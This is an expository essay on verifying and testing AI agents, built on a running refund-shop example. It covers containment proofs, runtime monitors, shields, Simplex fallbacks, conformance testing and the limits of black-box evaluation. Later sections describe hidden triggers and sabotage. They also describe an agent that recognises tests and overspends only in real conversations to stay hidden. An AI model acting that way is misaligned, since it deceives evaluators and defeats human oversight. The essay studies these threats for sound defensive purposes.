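*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a general method and applies it to agentic frameworks, the ordinary software that converts a language model's output into file reads, payments or messages. Its proofs represent the AI as a procedure with a declared output type and no body, which verification researchers call a havoc oracle. Because the procedure has no body, the verification tool has to allow for every value of the type. The type is a fixed list of possible actions with their arguments, such as "refund a cents to customer c".

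They describe the framework as a labelled transition system. It has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, a set of typed actions that the AI can emit, and a set of boundary events, which are the things the framework does to the outside world. A single step has the form

s —a/e→ s′

This means that if the AI emits action a while the framework is in state s, the framework may produce event e and move to state s′. In the shop, the state is t, the action is the order, and the event is either a payment order to the gateway or "no effect". Moon and Varshney require at least one step for every combination of state and action, so the framework's response is defined even for odd actions and the proof must cover them. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on single steps.

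The proof compares two transition systems that share the same actions. The abstract model is simple enough for people to see that it does what they want, and the implementation model is close to the actual code. For one day in the shop, let the abstract model keep a list of all the orders it has approved. It approves a new positive order if the list, with that order added, sums to at most 100,000, and otherwise has no effect. The implementation keeps only t. A state of one matches a state of the other if t equals the sum of the list. The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

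- The initial states match. In the shop, the empty list sums to 0 and t starts at 0.
- If two states match and the implementation can take a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that produces a corresponding event and leads to a matching state.
- For any such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the implementation's step satisfies the implementation's policy.

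Only the condition on steps takes work to prove. Suppose a faulty checker compares each order with 100,000 − t but never updates t. Every step satisfies the policy "send an order for a cents only if t + a is at most 100,000", but because t stays at 0, the checker lets through any number of orders. This checker does not refine the abstract model, because after an order for 40 euros the abstract list sums to 4,000 while t is still 0, and the abstract model has no other step that sends this order.

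The soundness theorem has two assumptions. The abstract model must satisfy its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and the implementation must refine the abstract model. Then every step of every run of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy, whichever AI chooses the actions. The proof builds an abstract run alongside the real one:

1. Take any AI and any run of the implementation with it, and write down the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
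2. The initial states match.
3. Suppose the states match after i steps. The implementation takes its next step on aᵢ, so the abstract model has a step on aᵢ with a corresponding event and a matching state at the end. By induction, there is a whole abstract run with the same actions.
4. The abstract model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and therefore for this one.
5. By the condition on policies, every step of the implementation satisfies its own policy too.

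The AI appears in this proof only as a sequence of actions. Line 4 covers every such sequence, whether the AI acts at random or plans many steps ahead.

The theorem itself covers only modelled events. Moon and Varshney add a corollary for the deployed software, that every effect it has on the outside world satisfies the policy if each of those effects corresponds to an event of the implementation model. This condition is a bridge premise. It rests on what they call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the typed actions. In the shop, the language model must have no access of its own to the gateway or the bank. The theorem cannot establish this, so somebody has to check it on the actual computers.

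### What the proof covered in practice

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a program is a graph. PocketFlow moves from one node to the next along the edge whose label matches the action just emitted. They proved the theorem for this loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's compiler translated the result into Python. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps. As far as Moon and Varshney know, nobody had verified an agentic framework deductively before. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and they say it remains to be shown that the method works for interfaces with dozens.

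Language models wrote the specification and the proofs. A model that can see the code may write a specification that just redescribes it, so the pipeline derives the safety property without showing the model the code. The pipeline then checks that the specification passes Dafny's parser and type checker, that verification fails when it strips the proof of its content, and that verification fails when it inserts a plausible error. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two example agents, once with access to the code and once without. All the proofs succeeded, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

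One of these successes, for the second example agent, still left a requirement gap. The agent reads documents from a permitted list, but the template for the safety property had no field for documents. Without access to the code, the language model recorded each document as a tool call, so the allowlist rule applied to it. With access, it left the record of tool calls empty because the agent calls no tools. "Every tool call is on the allowlist" is then true because there are none, and nothing in the proof restricts what the agent reads. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney report the problem themselves and propose another check to catch rules that hold only because there is nothing for them to apply to.

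They leave out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware, and no formal proof connects their implementation model to the running Python at those levels. When they tested the compiled program with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. For everything below the framework, they recommend an operating-system sandbox that confines the whole process.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what matters most in securing AI systems. Mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions ranked ninth. Permission frameworks for AI agents, which have a similar aim but are less formal, ranked third.

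### Which properties a layer can enforce

In the shop, the layer only had to keep a sum. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) establishes what a monitor can enforce in general if it observes only a program's steps and stops the program when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead examine the program itself, so they can draw conclusions about all of its possible runs.

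Schneider found that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. It must be a trace property, since the monitor observes only one run. A run that violates the policy at some point must not be able to satisfy it later, because the program might stop in between. And every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

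The shop's checker is what Schneider calls a security automaton, here with 100,001 states for the values of t. It can't enforce the demand that every valid claim eventually gets a refund, since that is a liveness property, or the secrecy of Anna's balance, since that is not a trace property. However, a monitor can enforce a stricter policy that implies secrecy. If it lets the agent send Ben only one standard apology, the wording can't depend on whether Anna is overdrawn. According to Schneider, all monitors that are said to prevent information leaks enforce a stricter policy like this.

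A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee refunds within fourteen days, because it can't stop the fourteenth day from ending. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login even though it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock. It cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because the action that completes the violation is a tick. In general, a monitor can enforce a property only if every violation comes from a finite initial sequence of actions ending in one the monitor could have prevented. Jackson and Zave's rule that specifications constrain only events the machine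 controls excludes the same cases.

Basin and colleagues also show that an algorithm can decide whether a policy is enforceable when a finite automaton describes the policy, though the problem is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete). No algorithm can decide this for every policy in the wider class of context-free languages.

A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces every looser one, and Schneider points out that the strictest policy permits no runs. Moon and Varshney's theorem also holds for a checker that drops every order, because "no effect" never violates the policy. To exclude such monitors, Basin and colleagues require both soundness, which means stopping every run that violates the policy, and transparency, which means never stopping a run that complies. The shop's checker is transparent because it drops an order only if the order itself would break S.

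A transparent layer still does not make the agent useful. A proof that covers every possible language model also covers one that never approves anything, so it cannot show that valid claims get paid. To show that, the owners need evidence about the language model they actually have. Instead, the layer could act on its own. Basin and colleagues mention other researchers' work on monitors that insert actions as well as suppress them, some of which can enforce properties that are not safety properties. A checker that recognised valid claims could pay them itself, but the shop would then have little need for the language model.

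### Shields and fallback controllers

The checker only has to look at the next order, but many physical systems need a layer that acts long before anything goes wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that waits until the next step would take the car over the edge would act too late, because the car has to brake well before that. They wanted a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, to stay within a safety specification even while it is learning.

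Their shield comes from a two-player game. In each round the environment chooses an input and the system chooses an output, and the system loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the play inside the winning region. It can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or after the learner and replace any unsafe action it chooses.

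The refund agent needs a little of this foresight if it refunds purchases in foreign currencies. Suppose the bank converts each refund later and adds a fee of up to 5 per cent, and the owners want at most 1,000 euros a day to leave the account, fees included. Let m be the money that has already left today and p the total of approved refunds that the bank hasn't converted yet. The bank's fees are the environment's moves. The system can win exactly when

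m + 1.05 p ≤ 1,000

A conversion cannot break this inequality if it already holds, because the money that leaves is never more than 1.05 times the refund. If the inequality fails, the bank can push the total over the limit by charging the full fee on everything. The shield therefore approves a new refund only if the inequality would still hold afterwards. At the start of the day, it allows 952 euros of refunds but not 953.

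The language model can again output anything, but the 5 per cent fee is an assumption about the bank. If some cards carry a 7 per cent fee, 952 euros of refunds can cost 1,018.64 euros. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the model of the environment to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment can do. This environment model can be very coarse. The state of the game above has only two numbers, and the game's size does not depend on the size of the language model.

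*Follow the STARs* (2025) similarly describes shields as layers that treat the learned controller as a black box. It contrasts them with methods that build the specification into training, which require retraining whenever the specification changes. With a separate shield, the owners could lower the limit to 800 euros without retraining anything.

A refund checker can always fall back on doing nothing, but an aircraft keeps moving when its controller stops. The Simplex architecture, a well-established design in control engineering, provides a second controller to fall back on. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional form. An unverified advanced controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to a baseline controller if the system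 could leave the safe region before the next check. Engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module.

The definitions in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) show why this works. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable states are a set of admissible states that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is running. Suppose a vehicle must not hit a wall. Its top speed is 20 metres per second and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the vehicle can cover 2 metres between checks, so the module switches to the baseline controller when the distance to the wall is below 42 metres. At 42 metres or more, the vehicle will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the advanced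 controller does until then. This is the same induction as for the refund checker, with "the state is recoverable" in place of "the total is within the limit".

The baseline controller can be much cruder than the advanced one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitoring permits it.

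Even the baseline controller need not be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification with checks while the system runs, using no information about either controller's internals. They prove the architecture safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally output unsafe commands, but the aircraft never collide. The checks still have to predict how an aircraft will move, so the result depends on a model of flight, though not on a model of the networks.

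### Where the trust goes

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to establish anything about the deployed system. For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney include the policy, the definitions of which states and events match, effect exclusivity, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the AI's raw output into typed actions. They do not include the AI, its training or its instructions. The proof still depends on many internals, but they are internals of the layer rather than of the AI.

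The other designs involve the same exchange. Schneider notes that a monitor's proof assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't alter the monitor's memory. To enforce "send no message after reading a file", someone has to identify every operation that sends a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. So the engineer needs to know a good deal about the program's internals, if only to be sure that every relevant step passes through the monitor. For Simplex, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the guarantee no longer holds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a school of thought that requires extensive verification of the monitor,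 the switch and the fallback so that nobody has to verify the advanced controller.

This is usually a good exchange. The refund checker is a few lines of code that people wrote to do one thing, so Barwise's confidence in models of ordinary programs applies to it. Nobody can yet give a comparable proof about a large language model. The exchange is worse when the interface allows many actions. Moon and Varshney remark that a framework letting the AI run arbitrary commands has a much weaker guarantee than one with a short list of actions. A policy for arbitrary commands would have to separate harmful commands from harmless ones, and proving that it does so would take more than a few lines.

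Moon and Varshney also claim that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every sequence of actions, and its premises concern ordinary software, which doesn't change when someone installs a better language model. But people are never certain that the premises are true, and the consequences of a false one depend on the AI. Moon and Varshney themselves cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that stayed hidden for nearly ten years. If the layer misses some effect, a weak language model may never produce it, just as the quiet shop's customers never asked for more than 1,000 euros in a day. The owners have less reason to expect such luck with a more capable model. They may therefore need stronger evidence for the same assumption before they install the next model, even though the proof stays the same.

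### Content, outcomes and guaranteed safe AI

Suppose the checker drops an order, and the agent then writes to the customer that the refund is on its way. This does not violate S. If replies are free text, no policy of the kind Moon and Varshney consider can prevent it, because those policies are conditions on actions, arguments, events and states. The checker processes a reply only as a string of characters, but whether the reply is true depends on its meaning. Moon and Varshney accept this limit and leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods.

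A narrower interface lets a proof cover slightly more. The shop could replace free text with standard messages and let the agent send "we have approved your refund" only after the checker has sent the order to the gateway. A proof can then cover the truth of that message, because it depends on events the layer has recorded. A proof still cannot cover "The money will reach you by Friday", because that depends on the bank. The restriction also means that the agent can tell customers only what someone wrote in advance.

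A proof about outcomes needs a description of the world as well as of the layer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, either as a proof or as a bound on the probability of failure. By their definition, the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution if possible. Without a world model, they note, a verifier can relate the system's inputs only to its outputs, not to the effects of those outputs.

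"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models range from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the proof doesn't need one because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that humans want in all contexts. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can bound how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

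The refund checker does well on these scales because its task is small. Apart from the checker's own clock and hardware, the proof of S assumes nothing about the world, including customers and banks, which puts it at level 5 for the world model. The proof is short enough for people to check, which is level 10 for the verifier. The specification is a hand-written rule for one limited property, which is level 3 of 7. Even the requirement R, that at most 1,000 euros leaves the account, needs a world model that includes a gateway.

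Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach doesn't depend on how the AI was created, and that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. The evidence for the guarantee may still come from the AI's internals, since some of the verifiers on their scale examine internal states to find failures faster, while others use only inputs and outputs. Containment verification is stricter because its proof would be the same for any AI behind the same interface.

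Modelling people is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the world model could instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier should then check that the specification holds for all of them. Containment verification treats the AI the same way. In both cases, the more behaviours the model allows, the fewer statements about outcomes the verifier can prove. Researchers disagree about whether world models can be accurate enough for the specifications people care about most.

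Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubts about the world model affect the conclusion. They conclude that if a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. Without that condition, the bound is 1 − nε, which is lower. If the shop's model of the gateway has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of being wrong on any given day, the owners can be about 90 per cent confident that R holds for 1,000 days. Over 10,000 days, the first formula gives 37 per cent and the second gives zero. For an autonomous car, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check the world model's assumptions during the journey, and a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions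 that takes over when the world model's assumptions fail.

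## What testing from the outside can establish

The proof about the refund checker depends on its code. Suppose instead that the owners rent the whole agent from a supplier who won't show them the code or the weights. Testers call such a system a black box. The owners can send it messages, watch which orders reach the gateway, and compare those orders with S. They may find violations this way, but can they ever conclude that there are none?

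### Counting states

This question has an exact answer for Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has finitely many states and responds to each input with an output and a move to a next state, both of which depend only on the current state and the input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. A version simpler than the zoo's, with no timing and no credit for extra coins, has two inputs, a coin (c) and a push (p), and two states:

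- When locked, the barrier blocks a push and stays locked. A coin unlocks it.
- When unlocked, the barrier lets one visitor through on a push and locks again. A further coin changes nothing.

A tester who can't see a machine's state can't use a test suite, a finite set of input sequences, to guarantee that every machine that passes it behaves as specified on all input sequences. This is true even if she can return the machine to its starting state between tests. Edward Moore proved it in 1956 in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. For any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further experiment. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can follow the specification for N inputs and do something else afterwards.

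But a machine that changes its behaviour after N inputs has to keep count of them somehow, and for that it needs extra states. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, and Vasilevskii, who published in 1973, independently showed that a finite suite is enough if the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states. Their method is now called the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write its suite as

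P · I^(≤k+1) · W

Here k is how many more states the machine may have than the specification. For each state of the specification, P contains a sequence that leads to it. I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, and W contains sequences that distinguish any two states. Each test joins one sequence from each set. For the turnstile, P consists of the empty sequence and c, while W needs only p, because a push has a different result in each state. If k = 0 and we drop tests that only repeat the beginning of a longer one, the suite consists of pp, ccp and cpp.

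Suppose that a machine passes all three and has at most two states. Then we can work out everything it does:

1. At the start it blocks a push, and after one coin it lets a push through. These must be different states, so they are the only ones. Call them A and B.
2. A push in A leads to a state that blocks the next push, by the test pp. Only A does that, so the machine has stayed in A.
3. A coin in B leads to a state that lets a push through, by ccp. That state is B.
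4. A push in B leads to a state that blocks the next push, by cpp. That state is A.
5. A coin in A leads to B, because that is how we chose B. This is the last of the four transitions, and all of them are as specified.

A faulty machine with three states can also pass pp, ccp and cpp. In this machine, the first push on the locked barrier is blocked but changes the state, and a second push is blocked but unlocks the barrier, so a visitor who pushes three times gets in free. The argument fails at line 2 because A is no longer the only state that blocks a push. If the tester allows for one extra state, the suite grows to six tests (cccp, ccpp, cpcp, cppp, pcp and ppp), and ppp exposes the fault.

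Each further state doubles the turnstile's suite, which has 3 · 2^k tests. Vaandrager and Melse point out that every yes/no variable in an implementation can double the number of states, so a few such variables are enough to make the suite unmanageable:

| Hidden yes/no variables | Most states possible | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 49,152 |
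| 4 | 32 | 3,221,225,472 |

In general, with n states in the specification, |I| inputs and e extra states, the number of tests is on the order of n² · |I|^(e+1). *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes e as a measure of the uncertainty about the black box. Even with e = 0, the refund checker would need something like 10¹⁵ tests, because it has 100,001 states and about as many orders that it could treat differently. At a million tests a second, these would take more than 30 years. The inductive proof is only a few lines long, but it requires the code.

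### The bound is a fact about internals

A tester who concludes from a complete suite that the agent conforms to S assumes that the agent has at most m states. S does not mention states, and she can't confirm this limit from the agent's inputs and outputs. For this reason, Peleska (2008) classifies Chow's method as grey-box testing, which uses some knowledge of a system's internals. He adds that because all hardware is finite, there is always some limit on the number of states, but it is far too large to be useful in practice. Vaandrager and Melse likewise see no sensible way to set a small limit on the number of states in a black box.

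Chow's own use of the method was less exposed to this problem. He generated the tests from a design that he could inspect, and compared the responses with an informal specification. His bound was therefore on the number of states in the correct design, which someone had to estimate by judgment. He tried the method with pencil and paper, assuming each time that the correct design had as many states as the one he was testing. In a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, about 400 test sequences revealed eight errors. In a process control module, 48 sequences revealed a subtle error that a tester who exercised every transition only once could have missed.

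Others have looked for assumptions that are easier to believe than that the implementation has few states. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the implementation lies at most k inputs away from a state that the sequences in P reach. They prove that the W-method's suite for k extra states is also complete for all such machines, which can have many more than k extra states. For the turnstile, the six tests for k = 1 cover machines with up to five states, and the 3,072 tests for k = 10 cover machines with up to 3,071. This helps a lot if bugs lie close to normal behaviour, but not against a turnstile that opens for free after one particular series of 40 coins and pushes, like the combination locks Moore used as an example.

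Kruger and colleagues assume instead that some inputs do nothing of interest. For a coffee machine with four inputs (a one-euro coin and three drink buttons), they reduce a suite of 112 tests to 12 by leaving out two of the buttons in the middle part of each test. They acknowledge that nobody can check such an assumption on a black box, and they combine several reduced suites to reduce the effect of a wrong assumption.

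A safety claim also doesn't require the implementation to be fully equivalent to the reference model. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example in which four tests establish that an implementation satisfies one requirement, while a fifth shows that it differs from the reference model in a way that doesn't affect that requirement. The result still depends on a bound on the implementation's number of states, here three. According to *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021), a tester who can see which inputs each state accepts may need a number of tests proportional to n rather than n², but the number still grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

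None of these methods is practical for a language model. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can distinguish about 10^5,000 texts, and may respond differently to each. Most deployed models also choose their words partly at random, so they aren't Mealy machines.

### Failure rates

For such systems testers usually give up the claim that no run violates the specification and estimate how often violations happen. Suppose that each trial fails with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in m trials is (1 − r)^m. The 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

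(1 − r)^m = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

The engineer's logs of 200 days without a breach thus give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 1.5 per cent a day, or five or six breaches a year. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty 200-day logs would show no breaches. The probability that the rate is below 1.5 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before she looked at the logs.

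Two papers from 1993 apply this arithmetic to aircraft, where engineers want catastrophic failures of critical software to be rarer than one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no one can measure such rates. By the rule above, the test would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. They also reject the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours only if their failures were independent, and testing for independence at that level takes as long as testing the rate.

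Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who has no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it about an even chance of lasting another t hours. They also consider other kinds of evidence, including formal proof and experience with similar products, and find that none of them, added to testing, is enough to establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

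The obstacle here is mainly time, which is less of a problem for software that engineers can run quickly and in many copies. The shop's supplier could simulate three million customer conversations and, if none went wrong, claim a failure rate below one in a million. The owners should worry about whether the simulated customers resemble their own.

A tester can use the formula 3/m without knowing the system's states, code or weights, but the trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. The tester must also notice every failure. The quiet shop's logs meet the requirements on the trials for another ordinary day, but not for the rush after Christmas.

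### When the test cases differ from the real ones

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how inaccurate an estimate can be when this assumption is false. In his setting, a model computes a hidden yes/no value from each input, and the inputs that give "yes" are called triggers. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one on all other inputs. A trigger appears with probability at most ε in a test and at least δ in deployment. L is the difference between the expected loss on triggers and the expected loss on other inputs, with losses between 0 and 1.

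This can happen without anyone planning it. Srivastava's examples are a self-driving car that is test-driven in hardly any snow but bought by someone in a snowy region, and a language model that is rarely tested on abusive language. Suppose the refund agent approves too much whenever a customer attaches a photographed receipt. One customer in five does so, but only one test conversation in 100,000 includes a photograph.

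Consider first a passive evaluator, who takes m independent samples from the test distribution and estimates the risk in deployment. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one and shows that for at least one of them, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The bound holds because, with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests contains a trigger. The evaluator then sees the same results whichever model she has, so she must give both the same estimate, although their risks in deployment differ by at least δL. For the refund agent, let ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2, L = 1 and m = 10,000. Then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

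That is a cautious figure. When the evaluator sees no trigger, her errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.09. Both figures are large compared with what the rule of three gives. After 10,000 clean trials, its 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, while the agent goes wrong with 20 per cent of real customers. The bound is correct for test conversations, but the owners asked about the failure rate with real customers. The evaluator would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one photographed receipt.

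Real evaluators don't only take samples. They look for trouble, and follow up whatever seems odd. For this adaptive evaluator, Srivastava lets a random function pick the triggers, so that every input is a trigger with probability ε whatever the evaluator has learned so far. In m attempts she finds one with probability at most mε, and the bound on her error becomes

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.000002. It is so small because a function that scatters triggers evenly makes them as rare in deployment as in tests. On average the unsafe model is hardly more dangerous than the safe one, and an evaluator who declares every model safe is off by only about one in 100,000. Srivastava acknowledges that the adaptive bound is of order ε for this reason. So the theorem doesn't support the worry that a clever evaluator might miss a danger affecting a fifth of all customers.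 Someone who tested the refund agent with photographs, foreign languages and angry customers in turn would find the fault within an afternoon.

Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers rare in tests but common in deployment when the evaluator is adaptive. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key, called the trapdoor. Each input to the model is now a pair (x, π), and the model misbehaves exactly when f(π) = x. Whoever runs the deployment has the trapdoor and can supply a matching π for every x, so every deployment input is a trigger and δ = 1. An evaluator with realistic computing time but no trapdoor can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe.

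This result rests on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute f, since otherwise she could choose any π and compute a trigger x = f(π). Finally, it requires someone on the deployment side to keep supplying triggers, so it is a result about sabotage. Srivastava says his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind.

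### Models that recognise tests

A model would not need a saboteur if it could tell for itself whether it was being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models to tell the two apart. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may score higher.

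The study measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. If a model does behave differently when an input looks real, that appearance is a trigger in Srivastava's terms, and the trials no longer resemble deployment in the respect that matters, however carefully the testers have copied the mix of customers.

An agent that recognises tests imperfectly can still hide failures from an evaluator. Suppose that an agent overspends whenever it takes a conversation to be real, and that it mistakes 1 per cent of tests for real conversations. In 10,000 tests the evaluator would see about 100 failures. She would know that something was wrong, but she might put the failure rate at 1 per cent when it was 80 per cent in deployment. To stay hidden through 10,000 tests, the agent would have to mistake a test for reality at most about once in 100,000 times (ε = 0.00001).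 An agent with a score of 0.83 could manage this, because the score is an average over all transcripts. The agent could ignore the doubtful cases and overspend only in the fifth of real conversations (δ = 0.2) that no tester could have invented, for example because the order number matches a parcel that the courier has really lost.

The owners can reduce this risk by making tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations with small changes. They could also sample from deployment, but then real money is at stake in each trial.

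### Letting the evaluator look inside

Srivastava's last theorem concerns a white-box evaluator, who can inspect the model's weights and activations. She uses a probe, a procedure that examines the internals for a given input and reports whether the hidden value is "yes". Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe recognises and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly passes. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the risk in deployment to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava gives this sample size as sufficient:

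m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η)

The formula no longer contains ε, so rare triggers no longer seem to pose a problem. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. If ε_R and η are both 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 samples.

But the white-box evaluator, as defined, can also sample from deployment, and the theorem uses at least m of those samples along with m test samples. The passive evaluator had no deployment samples. If she had them and could score the model's outputs, she could average the losses instead of using a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, about 740 deployment samples would give the same accuracy. Most of the apparent advantage of looking inside the model therefore comes from having seen the right inputs. The probe would matter if the evaluator had deployment inputs but couldn't score the model's outputs on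 them.

The proof also has a gap. Its formula for correcting the measured losses for the probe's mistakes is supposed to be right on average, but it can fail. If a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half the triggers (α₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5), every input it flags is a trigger, and the average loss on flagged inputs is already correct. The formula divides that average by 0.5, which doubles it. The sample size is a conjecture until someone repairs this step.

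Even a repaired theorem would take the probe's quality as given, which is a claim about internals because it means that a certain pattern of activations accompanies the hidden value on the inputs that occur in deployment. To measure α₁, the evaluator needs known triggers, which she couldn't find from the outside. She could plant a trigger and test the probe on it, as researchers do with backdoors, but a trigger that arose in training may look different inside the network.

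In practice, access is a matter of degree. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels for outside evaluators of the most advanced models:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators also see some internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
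- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine activations and gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes, and can train the model further.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels of access correspond to the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

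Different access levels help with different parts of the problem. Word probabilities make very rare outputs measurable. If the agent would approve a certain fraudulent claim once in a million attempts, an evaluator at AL1 might need three million attempts to notice. At AL2 she could compute the chance of that reply from the probabilities of its words, though she would still have to think of the claim. Knowing how the company will deploy the model helps her assess the sampling assumption, because she then knows which inputs to expect. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate assessments, especially by reducing false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Finding such a capability settles the question, but an evaluator who finds none has to argue that she searched well enough, and more access strengthens that argument.

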